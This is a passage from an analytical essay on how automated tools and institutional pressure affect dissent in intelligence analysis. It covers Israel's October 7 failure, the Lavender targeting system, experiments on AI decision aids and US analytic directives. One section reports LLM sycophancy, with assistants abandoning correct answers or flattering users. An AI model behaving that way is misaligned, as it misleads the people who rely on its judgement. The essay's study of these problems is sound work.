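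Ilnai's account also suggests that scepticism alone would not have been enough. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, took a call about the SIM cards at 3:20 a.m. and wrote himself a note: "Do not think this is nothing." He then listed a beach landing and a tunnel raid as possibilities, but not a mass invasion, although the military had held the Jericho Wall plan for more than a year.

Halevi and his officers also wanted to keep Hamas from learning that Israel could see the SIM cards, so they ordered quiet preparations. A senior air force official, told at 3:30 a.m. to avoid anything conspicuous, went back to sleep and woke to the sirens at 6:30. One former officer told Ilnai that Halevi used secrecy mainly to keep control of his subordinates. Either motive could have delayed a response even if the analysts had given more weight to the possibility of an attack.

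### The case against Unit 8200's turn to AI

The most direct claim that technology weakened dissent comes from *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald. More than a dozen people familiar with the systems, many of them speaking anonymously, described how Unit 8200 changed under Yossi Sariel. Sariel took command in February 2021 and had written a book predicting that AI could replace 80 percent of foreign-language intelligence analysts within five years.

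Three of these people said the unit cut Arabic specialists, removed several leaders who seemed resistant to AI, and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining. One said 60 percent of its staff were in engineering and technical jobs by October 2023, twice the share of a decade earlier. Previously, a junior analyst could bypass her boss and warn senior commanders. Two former senior military leaders said that the emphasis on technology had eroded this "culture of warning", and that this was a significant reason for the surprise. They gave the example of an experienced analyst who had found Hamas's battle plans but could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time.

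Dwoskin also writes that senior commanders received reports that gave no indication of whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human sources, which would make it harder to dispute a number. "Everything was treated as the same," a former official told her. An internal audit found that some of the software misinterpreted Arabic slang, but a commander who didn't know which findings came from the software couldn't tell which ones this problem might affect.

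Lawfare reports a similar complaint from a former official of the unit, who thought it had put new technology ahead of analysis. These critics were in a position to know, but some may have lost influence in the reorganisation, and Sariel declined to comment. Nobody in Dwoskin's account says that an algorithm classified Hamas as deterred, or that an officer rejected a warning because a score contradicted it.

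The NCO's warning also came from within Unit 8200 and relied on intercepted communications. The unit's technology had helped produce the right evidence, but an officer who read her analysis called it imaginary. The unit's commanders might have believed her if she had reached them, though the devil's advocate's experience gives reason to doubt it.

### What the military's inquiries found

Asharq Al-Awsat's *بعد 3 سنوات على «7 أكتوبر»... ماذا غيّرت إسرائيل في أجهزتها الاستخبارية؟* (2026) summarises the findings of the military's investigations into itself. Aman's own inquiries, made public in 2025, blamed a misreading of Hamas's strategy, plans and abilities, the lack of any warning in the final days, and poor collection on what Hamas intended. A panel of experts appointed by the new chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, then reviewed 25 investigations and interviewed about 80 officials. It concluded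 that there was enough information on the night to raise the alert if analysts had read it differently, and it criticised the organisation's culture.

These findings fit the *conceptzia* explanation better than the AI one, though a criticism of culture could also cover Dwoskin's complaint. Technology has received more blame this year. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) reports that Roni Numa, a reserve major general assigned to investigate the failures, blamed reliance on technology for an intelligence disaster in real time. In *50 years and one day* (2026), Milshtein, a former head of Aman's department for Palestinian affairs, lists confidence in technology over cultural understanding alongside groupthink and contempt for the enemy.

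In these arguments, "technology" covers much more than AI. Israel relied on a $1.5 billion border barrier with sensors and remote-controlled guns, which was supposed to reduce the number of soldiers needed there. Hamas disabled the sensors at the start of the attack. Israel also relied on intercepts because it had few human sources left in Gaza. That was partly because Israeli officers had little access to recruit anyone after Israel's settlers left in 2005 and Hamas took over in 2007.

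Israeli intelligence officials made several of the most damaging decisions for reasons unrelated to automation. In 2021, they reduced the staff working on Gaza and stopped collecting there at night and at weekends, because Iran and other threats seemed more urgent. Aman closed the unit that followed Arabic media the same year. Unit 8200 stopped listening to Hamas's hand-held radios because it considered this a waste of effort.

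It is therefore reasonable to attribute the limited human intelligence on Gaza partly to a preference for technical collection. Accounts from a few former officers make it plausible that the push for AI also made it harder for junior analysts to reach commanders. The public evidence does not support the stronger claim that analysts or commanders deferred to an automated judgement about Hamas. It does not fit the other routes very well either. The first warnings came months ahead, so a lack of time was not the main problem. The senior commander who threatened a border lookout with a court martial if she kept talking "nonsense" was objecting to her contradicting people, not to her overriding a machine.

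On 4 October 2026, Zamir told senior officers that the army was concluding its investigations of the 7 October attack. Fabian reports in *At conference 3 years on from Oct. 7, IDF chief says military* that Zamir gave a certificate of appreciation to "Vav", a Unit 8200 NCO whose warnings senior officers had ignored. Zamir said commanders must not allow "a culture of pleasing, intellectual tyranny, or suppression of critical thinking".

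The award may encourage others, but it came three years late, after events had proved her right. Analysts would learn more from how the army treats someone whose sincere warning turns out to be wrong. In August, *Israel is repeating failures that led to October 7, report warns* (Gordon and Rubinstein, 2026) covered a report by the October Council, a group that includes survivors and bereaved families. The council's report found that personnel were still afraid to raise warnings.

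### Lavender and the confidence commanders accepted

In the war that followed, the Israeli military used a system called Lavender, which scores Palestinians on how likely they are to belong to a militant group. The Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender flagged before approving a strike, which sounds like severe automation bias.

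Kahn and colleagues think the reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. They rely on Dwoskin, whose sources said vetting a target from Lavender or a related system took from three minutes to five hours. Two of her sources said the military had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and reduced this to one at the start of the war.

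That reduction was a command decision. Suppose commanders know that a system is wrong about one person in ten and approve strikes on that basis. An officer who follows their rule for 100 people will wrongly approve about ten, even if he trusts the system only as much as its accuracy warrants. The commanders' decision may be indefensible, but more training in automation bias won't change it. If the officer's error rate is far above one in ten because he skips the required check, over-reliance is a better explanation.

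A soldier told Dwoskin that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's prediction. Another source said that at times the only check was whether the target was male. Excessive trust in the AI could explain this, but so could haste or indifference to whether the person was a militant. The personnel in the *Black Box Warfare* experiments trusted AI less than they trusted human officers, which is some reason not to assume that trust was the cause. The Israeli military denies that its use of AI endangers lives. It says that an officer must approve every recommendation and that the tools have made targeting more accurate.

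An officer who doubts one of Lavender's predictions can look for evidence against it, but if the commanders' rule allows a strike on the evidence behind the prediction, he has to persuade them to change the rule.

### When the pressure is political

Leaders can also weaken dissent without software. In April 2025 the National Intelligence Council, which writes the American agencies' joint assessments, concluded that the Venezuelan government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua in the United States. This undercut the Trump administration's legal argument for deporting alleged members. In May Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, dismissed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof.

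Gabbard's office said she was acting against the politicisation of intelligence. Critics thought she was punishing the two officials for an unwelcome conclusion. Emails that became public showed that her acting chief of staff had asked for the analysis to be rewritten so that nobody could use it against her or the president. Whatever her reasons, analysts elsewhere could easily conclude that some findings were dangerous to write. In the public accounts, no automated aid played a part in the dispute.

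Politics affected Israel's assessment of Gaza too. Hanauer and Connell argue that the government's priorities drew resources to the West Bank and other threats, and that the belief that Hamas was deterred suited its leaders. An intelligence service could still have disregarded a very good warning tool.

Fear of political leaders and the influence of a drafting tool can also look the same from outside, because both reduce the number of recorded dissents. One way to tell them apart is to compare subjects. Fear should suppress dissent mostly on questions the leaders care about, such as Venezuela in 2025. If a drafting tool were responsible, dissent should also decline on subjects that no minister follows, starting in the offices that adopted the tool first.

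## Designing tools that support disagreement

An agency can choose software that makes it easier for analysts to doubt a machine's answer. A tool can prompt analysts to record their judgement before showing its answer, lay out evidence for several hypotheses, explain its advice, use an LLM to generate arguments against a draft, or help build an analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) matrix. Researchers have tested the first three in controlled experiments, mostly with members of the public doing short tasks. There is much less evidence on the last two.

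### Asking for a judgement before showing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes a person stop and reason before going on, such as a checklist or a requirement that a doctor first rule out another diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with AI advice in an online experiment with 199 people.

For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI gave good advice on 75 percent of the meals. On the rest, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else. In one forcing design, people answered first and could change their answer after seeing the advice. In the second, they had to click a button to see the advice, and in the third they had to wait 30 seconds for it. For comparison,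 some people saw the advice and an explanation immediately, and others had no AI.

| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Advice and explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals where the AI was right (calculated from the other rows) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

On meals where the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers, a gain of 19 points, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. On meals where the AI was right, accuracy fell by about 5 points. The designs made almost no difference overall, apparently because people also rejected more of the good advice. At those rates, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 79 percent of the time. That threshold is very rough because the five-point loss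 could be chance. An intelligence service that fears one missed invasion more than several false alarms might want the forcing step even with a more accurate AI.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment does not show that recording a judgement first works any better than a 30-second wait. But a recorded judgement has other uses, which the experiment did not measure. A reviewer can see what the analyst thought before the software influenced her, and an agency can combine independent judgements.

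Experts who make a judgment before seeing an AI's advice can also become too reluctant to use it. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies of radiologists which concluded that those who judged first were less likely to use an AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate.

People tend to dislike being slowed down. In Buçinca's experiment, the people who did best when the AI was wrong tended to trust the system less and to be less willing to use it again. An agency that chose software by analysts' preference could easily pick the version that lets the most errors through. A researcher quoted in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, expects professionals in fields such as health care and law to tolerate more friction than consumers do. That seems reasonable, though analysts working to a minister's deadline may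 tolerate less than the researcher expects.

Later results are mixed. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, with 264 and 210 people, in which participants looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected short texts.

Showing people part of an explanation, so that they had to work out the rest, reduced their reliance on incorrect suggestions. *AI Watchdog* (2026), in what looks like a summary of the same work, reports that showing the complete solution worked even better. It also describes a test in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations.

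The content of the forcing step may matter too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI drafts for five writing tasks, along with the plan behind each draft. Three of the five contained planted errors. One group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, a second picked a critical step and considered what would happen if it changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

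The people who examined assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and those who asked "what if" accepted the most. That difference was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the people who had no forcing step. The evidence that assumption questions reduce over-reliance therefore comes from comparing them with "what if" questions, which may have increased it.

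A second analysis, adjusted for differences between people and tasks, reverses the accuracy ranking of the four groups and finds the flawed drafts easier to judge rather than harder. But Ghosh and colleagues describe the two rankings as consistent, so the adjusted analysis may have modelled wrong answers instead of right ones by mistake. If so, it favours the assumption questions, even over no forcing step. Until someone checks, the result is weak evidence either way.

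### Showing evidence instead of an answer

Buçinca's forcing designs still end with a recommendation. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes leaving the recommendation out. He imagines one friend who tells you what to do and defends that advice, and another who asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. When he asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, only three chose the first. Their answers show that the idea is popular but don't establish whether it works.

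In Miller's proposal, "evaluative AI", the software may narrow the options to a manageable set, but the person chooses which to explore and makes the decision. He intends it for medium- or high-stakes decisions where the person has time to explore and will be accountable for the result. Many intelligence assessments fit that description. The approach is also close to ACH, with software supplying the entries in the matrix.

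Le and colleagues built a version that uses the weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of a ratio. The top of the ratio is the probability of seeing an item if the hypothesis is true, and the bottom is the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis and a ratio below 1 counts against it. For the border example, with the opening probabilities of 60, 20 and 20 percent, the ratios are:

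| Evidence | Exercise | Attack | Bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troop movement | 0.89 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Field hospitals moved | 0.22 | 5.60 | 0.80 |
| Exercise announced | 1.56 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Ammunition drawn | 0.36 | 3.56 | 0.86 |

The table clearly shows that the hospitals and the ammunition are the main evidence for an attack, while the announcement has no bearing on it. But the table can mislead by making the hospitals appear to count against a bluff, because an attack explains them so much better. The hospitals are twice as likely under a bluff as under an exercise, so an analyst who has ruled out an attack should treat them as evidence for a bluff. A tool for competing analysis should let analysts compare any two hypotheses directly.

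In two experiments, Le and colleagues asked people to judge from six features whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. Some saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it, some saw only that evidence, and some saw evidence for and against all three prices without a prediction. The last group was the most accurate. They relied less on wrong predictions than people who saw the prediction, but made slightly less use of correct ones. They also drew more on the displayed evidence than on their own background knowledge. This may be good for someone guessing house prices, but an analyst who has followed an army for 20 years may know things the display leaves out.

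Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, given 20 facts about them. He scored the estimates by their average squared difference from the truth. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25.

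| Help given | Average error score | Average time per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 seconds |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 seconds |
| Evidence for and against, always visible | 0.185 | 56 seconds |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 seconds |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 52 seconds |

The extra time was statistically significant, but the differences in accuracy were not, so the apparently poor result for evidence on request could be due to chance. Only 57 of the 91 people who could request the evidence opened it in every round. When they described their reasoning afterwards, they mentioned an average of 1.6 facts about the individuals, compared with 3.1 among people who had no AI. Withholding a recommendation evidently doesn't guarantee that people will think harder for themselves.

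The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. Le and colleagues put evidence on the screen by default, while Kornowicz hid it behind buttons in the version closest to Miller's proposal. Kornowicz's AI was also not much better than his participants, so even perfect use of its evidence might not have helped them much. Le and colleagues found that evidence worked better than the other kinds of help, but they had no unaided group, so they could not tell whether it worked better than no help.

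Both teams had a fixed list of answers and could calculate likelihoods from many past cases, 1,920 houses in one experiment and 7,708 people in the other. Intelligence analysts don't have that many comparable cases for a question such as whether a country will invade its neighbour. In an intelligence tool, an analyst or an LLM would have to estimate most of the likelihoods, and the display would look just as precise if those estimates were badly wrong.

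### When explanations help

Developers often respond to worries about over-reliance by having the software explain its advice. In Buçinca's experiment, people who saw wrong advice with an explanation picked the right ingredient only 8 percent of the time. No group saw advice without an explanation, so the explanations may not have made matters worse, but they clearly didn't protect people. Miller cites research in which even explanations with no useful information made people overconfident.

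*Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* offers a reason for these failures. It argues that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the benefit, and that explanations can help when checking is worth the effort. *AI Watchdog* reports that, across the paper's five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out.

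The most useful explanation a tool can give an analyst may be a link to the source. For example, a summary might say that an officer mentioned fuel for the journey home. If one click plays those ten seconds of the call with a translation, the analyst can check the claim faster than she could find the passage herself. Three paragraphs on why the general staff probably intends an exercise would help her much less, because she would have to redo the assessment to check them.

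Explanations can reduce algorithm aversion and still make decisions worse. According to the abstract on Schneier on Security, explanation features made the Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* less averse to the targeting system's advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system recommends 100 strikes, 60 justified and 40 unjustified. Without explanations, officers approve 45 of the justified strikes and 15 of the unjustified ones. With explanations, they approve 52 and 28. Approvals rise from 60 to 80, but correct decisions fall from 70 to 64 because approvals of unjustified strikes nearly double.

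### An LLM as devil's advocate

An LLM can argue against a draft at any time, without the career risk a human dissenter may face. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang et al., 2024) tested LLM advocates that challenged either an AI's recommendation or the group's majority view. It found some evidence that groups relied on the AI more appropriately when the advocate challenged the AI's recommendation. This suggests that when analysts start from an AI-generated draft, an agency should direct the criticism at that draft before the analysts form a consensus around it.

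*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) gives instructions for such an advocate in a task about choosing the best applicant. The LLM must identify the group's current favourite, pick a rival candidate and give strong reasons for the rival in no more than 75 words. It must not invent facts or say which attributes matter most.

These are sensible precautions, but they would limit an advocate in intelligence work. An advocate told not to say which evidence matters could not point out that hospitals are diagnostic and troop movements are not. One that works only from the group's discussion can't supply a report that a triage tool buried. An agency would do better to give the advocate access to the underlying reports and make it cite them.

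If devil's advocate software challenges every draft, the presence of a challenge also gives analysts no information about whether a draft is wrong. Suppose 10 of every 100 drafts are wrong. If the software challenges all 100, only one challenge in ten concerns a wrong draft, and analysts may soon stop reading them. If it challenges 80 percent of the wrong drafts and 20 percent of the sound ones, it makes 26 challenges, of which 8, or about 31 percent, concern wrong drafts. Analysts would have more reason to pay attention, but the software would miss two wrong drafts, and analysts might take the lack of a challenge as approval.

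People assigned to argue against a view persuade less than sincere dissenters, and an LLM told to object is clearly an assigned advocate. Colleagues may wonder what evidence led a sincere dissenter to risk their reputation, but they won't wonder that about an LLM. The LLM might still help a person who sincerely disagrees. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member of a group reported feeling less isolated because of the LLM's objections: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". However, the effect on decisions was subtle, and another junior participant questioned whether it was worth the mental effort.

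*Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) proposes an AI-mediated devil's advocate for people in the minority, and the related *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) examines counterargument and mediation as ways to help them. If such a system presented a junior analyst's objection as its own, her director could not punish her for it, and analysts might raise more objections. But her colleagues would no longer know that someone who had read the reports believed it, and would probably give it less weight. If the team is large enough to keep her anonymous, the system could reduce this loss by saying that an unnamed analyst with access to the evidence holds the view.

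### Software that helps with the matrix

Software for structured analysis is older than LLMs. *Toward a Computational Theory of Evidence-Based Reasoning for Instructable Cognitive Agents* (2019) describes Cogent, an assistant for intelligence analysts. The analyst thinks of the possible answers, and Cogent helps her lay out how each item of evidence supports a conclusion, how credible it is, and where an assumption fills a gap. When she changes an assumption or adds a report, Cogent updates the conclusion.

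*GroundWork* (2026) uses LLMs for a similar job. In its intelligence scenario, an analyst writes two competing judgements about the next five years and evaluates both against a collection of documents. Because she has to write both, the rival judgement is on the screen from the start. The researchers evaluated the tool with worked scenarios and comments from experts, which can show that it meets a need experts recognise, but not that its users make better judgements.

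Software could do Heuer's sixth step, checking how far a conclusion depends on a few items, with very little effort. In the border example, removing the hospital report lowers the probability of an attack from 86 to 51 percent, and removing the ammunition report lowers it to 63. Removing the announcement or the troop movement lowers it only to 83 or 85. An analyst with time to check only two reports would therefore choose those on the hospitals and the ammunition. She can't tell from this calculation that the list of hypotheses is incomplete, however, and if an LLM estimated the likelihoods, she needs to check those too.

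The most ambitious public project is REASON, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies. IARPA's *REASON* page compares the planned software to an automated grammar checker. The analyst would still write the report. As she drafts it, the software would suggest evidence she has not considered, including contrary evidence, and help her determine which alternative explanation has the strongest support.

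IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) illustrates the need for such tools with the case of Curveball, the source who fabricated virtually all of the American intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons laboratories. People discounted or ignored contrary evidence and did not tell policymakers about signs that he was fabricating. Better search might have helped analysts find evidence they had overlooked, but it would have helped less with evidence they had seen and dismissed.

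IARPA planned to spend nearly four years on REASON, with an independent team testing the systems, and acknowledged that success was not guaranteed. Proposals were due in May 2023, so the work may run into 2027. IARPA's two pages on the programme give no results. The planned tests cover whether analysts find valuable evidence, identify weaknesses in reasoning and produce better reports. A judge can grade a report's reasoning immediately but must wait for events to show whether its conclusion was right, so the tests could show better reasoning long before anyone knows whether REASON affects accuracy.

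A useful trial could compare three groups of analysts on unfamiliar past cases: one working as usual, one filling in an ACH matrix by hand, and one using software that fills in the matrix with some planted errors. Researchers would measure each group's accuracy and count how many planted errors the third group caught.

### Are alternatives now cheap enough to test routinely?

An LLM can write the case for a bluff in under a minute, while an analyst might take a day. This helps because analysts often skip competing analysis when they are short of time. With such a tool, a supervisor could reasonably expect every important draft to include an opposing case.

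But somebody still has to read and check that case. IARPA says it does not intend REASON to increase analysts' workload. In Kornowicz's experiment, people who could request evidence took about a quarter longer than people without AI, on a task far simpler than an intelligence assessment. A tool that gets people to consider alternatives will probably slow them down, and if an agency expects no delay, its analysts may generate alternatives without reading them.

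A long list of hypotheses can also hide the alternative that matters. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark of how well LLMs generate hypotheses, lists several techniques for generating them, including ACH and morphological analysis. Morphological analysis splits a problem into three to five dimensions and examines every combination of their possible values. Four dimensions with four values each produce 256 combinations. The benchmark instructs its judge to read every hypothesis in full, which few analysts with a deadline would do.

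Suppose an analyst has time to examine five alternatives, chosen at random. A list of 10 has a 70 percent chance of including the bluff, so she has a 35 percent chance of examining it (0.7 × 5/10). A list of 40 has a 95 percent chance of including the bluff, but her chance of examining it falls to about 12 percent (0.95 × 5/40). Ranking the list by probability won't necessarily help, because the most important alternatives are often unlikely. It might be better to group them by what the minister would do if they were true. Many of the 256 combinations would call for the same response, so the analyst could examine one or two from each group.

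LLMs also tend to agree with the people who use them, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that AI assistants often gave up correct answers when users challenged them. The paper traced part of the problem to training on human ratings, since people sometimes rate a convincing response that matches their views above a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it had become too flattering. Developers have since replaced these models, so an agency would need to measure sycophancy in the system it uses. It could have one analyst give the LLM a set of reports and say she expects an exercise, have another give it the same reports and say she expects an attack, and then compare the answers.

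Agreement from a sycophantic model is very weak evidence that an analyst is right. Suppose she is right 70 percent of the time, and the model agrees with her in 90 percent of the cases where she is right and 70 percent of those where she is wrong. Its agreement should raise her confidence only from 70 to 75 percent. If it instead agreed in only 30 percent of the cases where she was wrong, its agreement should raise her confidence to 88 percent.

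Telling the model to disagree doesn't solve this problem. It will then produce objections because the analyst asked for them, and she still won't learn whether it would have raised any unprompted. A better precaution is to keep her conclusion out of the prompt. That is easy when she asks for evidence on several hypotheses, but impossible when the software comments on her draft, as REASON is meant to. Recording her first judgement before she asks for the model's view protects it from the model's influence, but she should record it outside the conversation so that it doesn't affect the model's answer.

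## Rules and offices that protect competing analysis

Analysts can ignore software that lays out every hypothesis. American agencies therefore work under rules that require analysts to consider alternatives, and under separate rules that require agencies to test and audit their AI. Very little in either set of rules covers analysts who rely on AI while considering alternatives.

### The 2004 Act

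Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken estimate on Iraq. The Act created the post of director of national intelligence to oversee all the intelligence agencies. The director must ensure that agencies regularly carry out competitive analysis and that policymakers hear about differences in judgement. The director must also make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies conduct, "as appropriate", alternative analysis, which the Act equates with red-team analysis.

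*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) describes a further provision on analytic integrity, which makes someone responsible for ensuring that finished assessments are timely, objective, free of political considerations, based on all available sources and properly argued. The Act also gives analysts an official to approach about bias or political pressure.

Congress let the director decide when alternative analysis is appropriate and did not mention software. But the integrity requirement covers finished assessments, so it applies to an LLM's draft once an agency issues it.

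### What Directive 203 asks of an assessment

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) put these duties into practice through Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive replaced a 2007 version, and later amendments have changed only its provisions on the ombuds and on training. It requires analytic products to be objective, independent of politics, timely and based on all available sources. They must also meet nine tradecraft standards, and automated aids could weaken adherence to most of them.

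| Tradecraft standard | What it asks for | Possible weak point with an automated aid |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources | Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods | The analyst may not know that software chose or translated a source |
| 2. Uncertainty | State and explain likelihood and confidence | An LLM's "likely" may have no calculation behind it |
| 3. Facts and judgements | Separate information from assumptions and judgements | A machine summary can blend them |
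| 4. Alternatives | Identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses | Software can add an alternative that nobody considered |
| 5. Relevance | Address what the reader needs and what follows from the analysis | None specific |
| 6. Argument | Reason clearly and acknowledge contrary information | A search tool may have buried the contrary information |
| 7. Change and difference | Explain changed judgements and report significant disagreements | Agencies may agree because they share a tool |
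| 8. Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgement possible | Only later events can show whether it was |
| 9. Visuals | Use graphics where they help | A displayed score can look too precise |

ODNI defines the analysis of alternatives as "the systematic evaluation of differing hypotheses". It matters most when a judgement is very uncertain, the subject is complex, or an unlikely event would have serious consequences. The analyst should discuss things like an alternative's assumptions, likelihood and implications, and name signs that would make it more or less probable. In the border example, she would describe the bluff, say how probable it is, and tell the minister that crews leaving their vehicles uncovered for satellites to see would suggest a bluff.

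The fourth standard only recommends that analysts do this, using the word "should", and agencies may adapt all the standards to a product's purpose, deadline and readers. The general rule on objectivity is stricter, since analysts "must consider alternative perspectives and contrary information". Neither rule requires ACH, a devil's advocate or a red team. Leaving the choice of technique open is sensible, given ACH's poor record in experiments.

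The directive also does not specify when in the work an analyst must consider alternatives. This matters more when she drafts with an LLM, because she can accept its main judgement and then ask it for a paragraph on alternatives. A reader could not tell the result from the work of an analyst who had started with three hypotheses.

Directive 203 also defines the terms analysts use for probability. "Unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. When the search tool hid the reports on hospitals and ammunition, the estimated probability of an attack fell from 86 to 22 percent, so the analyst would have written "unlikely" instead of "very likely", and either term would have complied with the directive.

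Under the seventh standard, analysts should consider significant differences in judgement, "such as between two IC analytic elements", and tell readers about them. (The IC, or intelligence community, is all the agencies together.) The directive doesn't specify where a dissent must appear, so an agency could put one in an annex, as happened with the uranium dissent on Iraq. The words "such as" could cover a disagreement inside one agency, but the directive gives an individual analyst no explicit right to have her dissent printed.

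### Grading the document

ODNI checks finished products on selected subjects or regions against the standards and reports its findings to Congress. Each agency also runs its own reviews and reports on them every year.

A reviewer who reads only the finished document can check that it contains an alternative, but not whether considering that alternative made any difference. McMahon, citing Welton Chang's work, distinguishes following tradecraft standards from analytic performance. Drafting tools could widen the gap between the two, especially since the CIA's "co-workers" will compare drafts against those standards.

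Suppose reviewers find a paragraph on alternatives in 60 of 100 products one year and in 95 the next, after the agency introduces a drafting tool. Analysts may be considering more alternatives, or the software may be adding the paragraph. To find out, reviewers could ask for the first saved version of each draft, count the hypotheses in it, and check how often the stated probability changed before publication. If it almost never changed, the alternatives probably had little effect on the analysts' judgments.

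### The ombuds and the limits of complaining

An analyst who thinks an assessment is biased or politicised can go to ODNI's Analytic Ombuds, a senior executive with no other post at ODNI. The ombuds can counsel analysts, arbitrate, make recommendations and open inquiries, but has no stated power to change an assessment. Analysts at other agencies must first use their own agency's procedures, unless they believe these won't keep the matter confidential. The ombuds operates independently but reports to the deputy director in charge of how the agencies apply the standards.

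The ombuds can look into any problem of analytic tradecraft, including a complaint that software left out a hypothesis. But analysts can only complain about problems they notice, so the office is better able to deal with a supervisor who insists on a tool's wrong answer than with a call that the tool never showed anyone. Directive 203 already requires the ombuds to set requirements for tracking and categorising complaints, so adding a category for automated tools would take little work.

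Leaders can also use the standards against their own analysts. In February 2026 the CIA announced that Director Ratcliffe had ordered 19 products retracted or substantially revised because they failed tradecraft standards and were not independent of politics (CIA, 2026). The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel from outside the agencies, had identified the 19 after reviewing hundreds of products.

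The agency published redacted versions of three of the 19 retracted reports. A former executive reviewer of the President's Daily Brief read them and wrote in The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* that they stated their judgements clearly, cited their reporting and gave no policy advice. He argued that the retractions risked teaching analysts which conclusions were acceptable. His reading of three reports can't show whether the other 16 deserved retraction. Both sides appealed to the same standards, so much depends on who applies them.

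In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) argues that firings and revoked security clearances are teaching analysts to stay silent. A confidential complaints office can't do much for an analyst who expects to lose her job over the judgement itself.

### What falls between Directives 203 and 505

ODNI signed a separate directive on AI on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. *Artificial Intelligence* (ODNI Directive 505, 2025) requires each agency to appoint a chief AI officer, register its models, test them for unexpected changes in performance and audit them periodically. ODNI later amended it to remove the diversity office's role.

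Several of its provisions protect analysts' judgement. Analysts remain responsible for analysis that draws on AI, and they must be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" an AI system's findings "when appropriate". Agencies must tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless secrecy prevents it. Where relevant, agencies must also design AI so that analysts can follow Directive 203.

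Directive 505 prohibits unlawful discrimination and instructs officials to address unintended bias in AI, but it leaves analytic bias to Directive 203. The standards in Directive 203 date from 2015 and, as McMahon notes, don't explicitly address technology. They call for analysts to be aware of their own assumptions and alert to the influence of existing judgements. McMahon thinks a fair reading extends this to other influences on an analyst's reasoning. That is reasonable, since an LLM's draft is a judgement that exists before the analyst has made her own. But an agency could also defend a narrower reading.

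Neither directive checks for over-reliance, because Directive 505 requires audits of the AI and Directive 203 requires reviews of the document. An audit of the LLM would give the same accuracy for the two analysts described earlier, who accept 90 and 30 percent of its wrong drafts. Reviewers of their documents would not find the difference unless they knew which drafts were wrong.

Another gap is triage, where software ranks material for analysts to read. A label works well on a machine translation, but it isn't clear that software has "substantially influenced" an intercepted call by ranking it first. If it ranks another call 9,000th, nobody reads that call or any label on it. Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the sources behind a judgement, but not those a tool ranked too low for anyone to read. Edmondson argues that modern tradecraft has to account for such selection effects.

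The right to reject a machine's finding is also weak. An agency could comply just by adding a "reject" button to its software. The directive doesn't say who decides when rejection is appropriate, require a record of it, or protect an analyst whose rejection turns out to be wrong.

Neither directive calls for checking whether two agencies that agree used the same model. The model registry could help, because other agencies can search it. Officials coordinating an assessment would also need to know which model each analyst used.

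When staff lawfully use AI that is free to the public and that no agency has modified, the only part of Directive 505 that applies is the requirement for a common risk-management framework. An analyst who asked a free public chatbot to explain troop movements reported in the newspapers could therefore get her whole list of hypotheses from software exempt from the rules on labels and audits. Directive 203 could also leave some AI output uncovered, because it applies to analytic products and an agency might not count an image labelled entirely by software as one.

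### Citing machines and testing them

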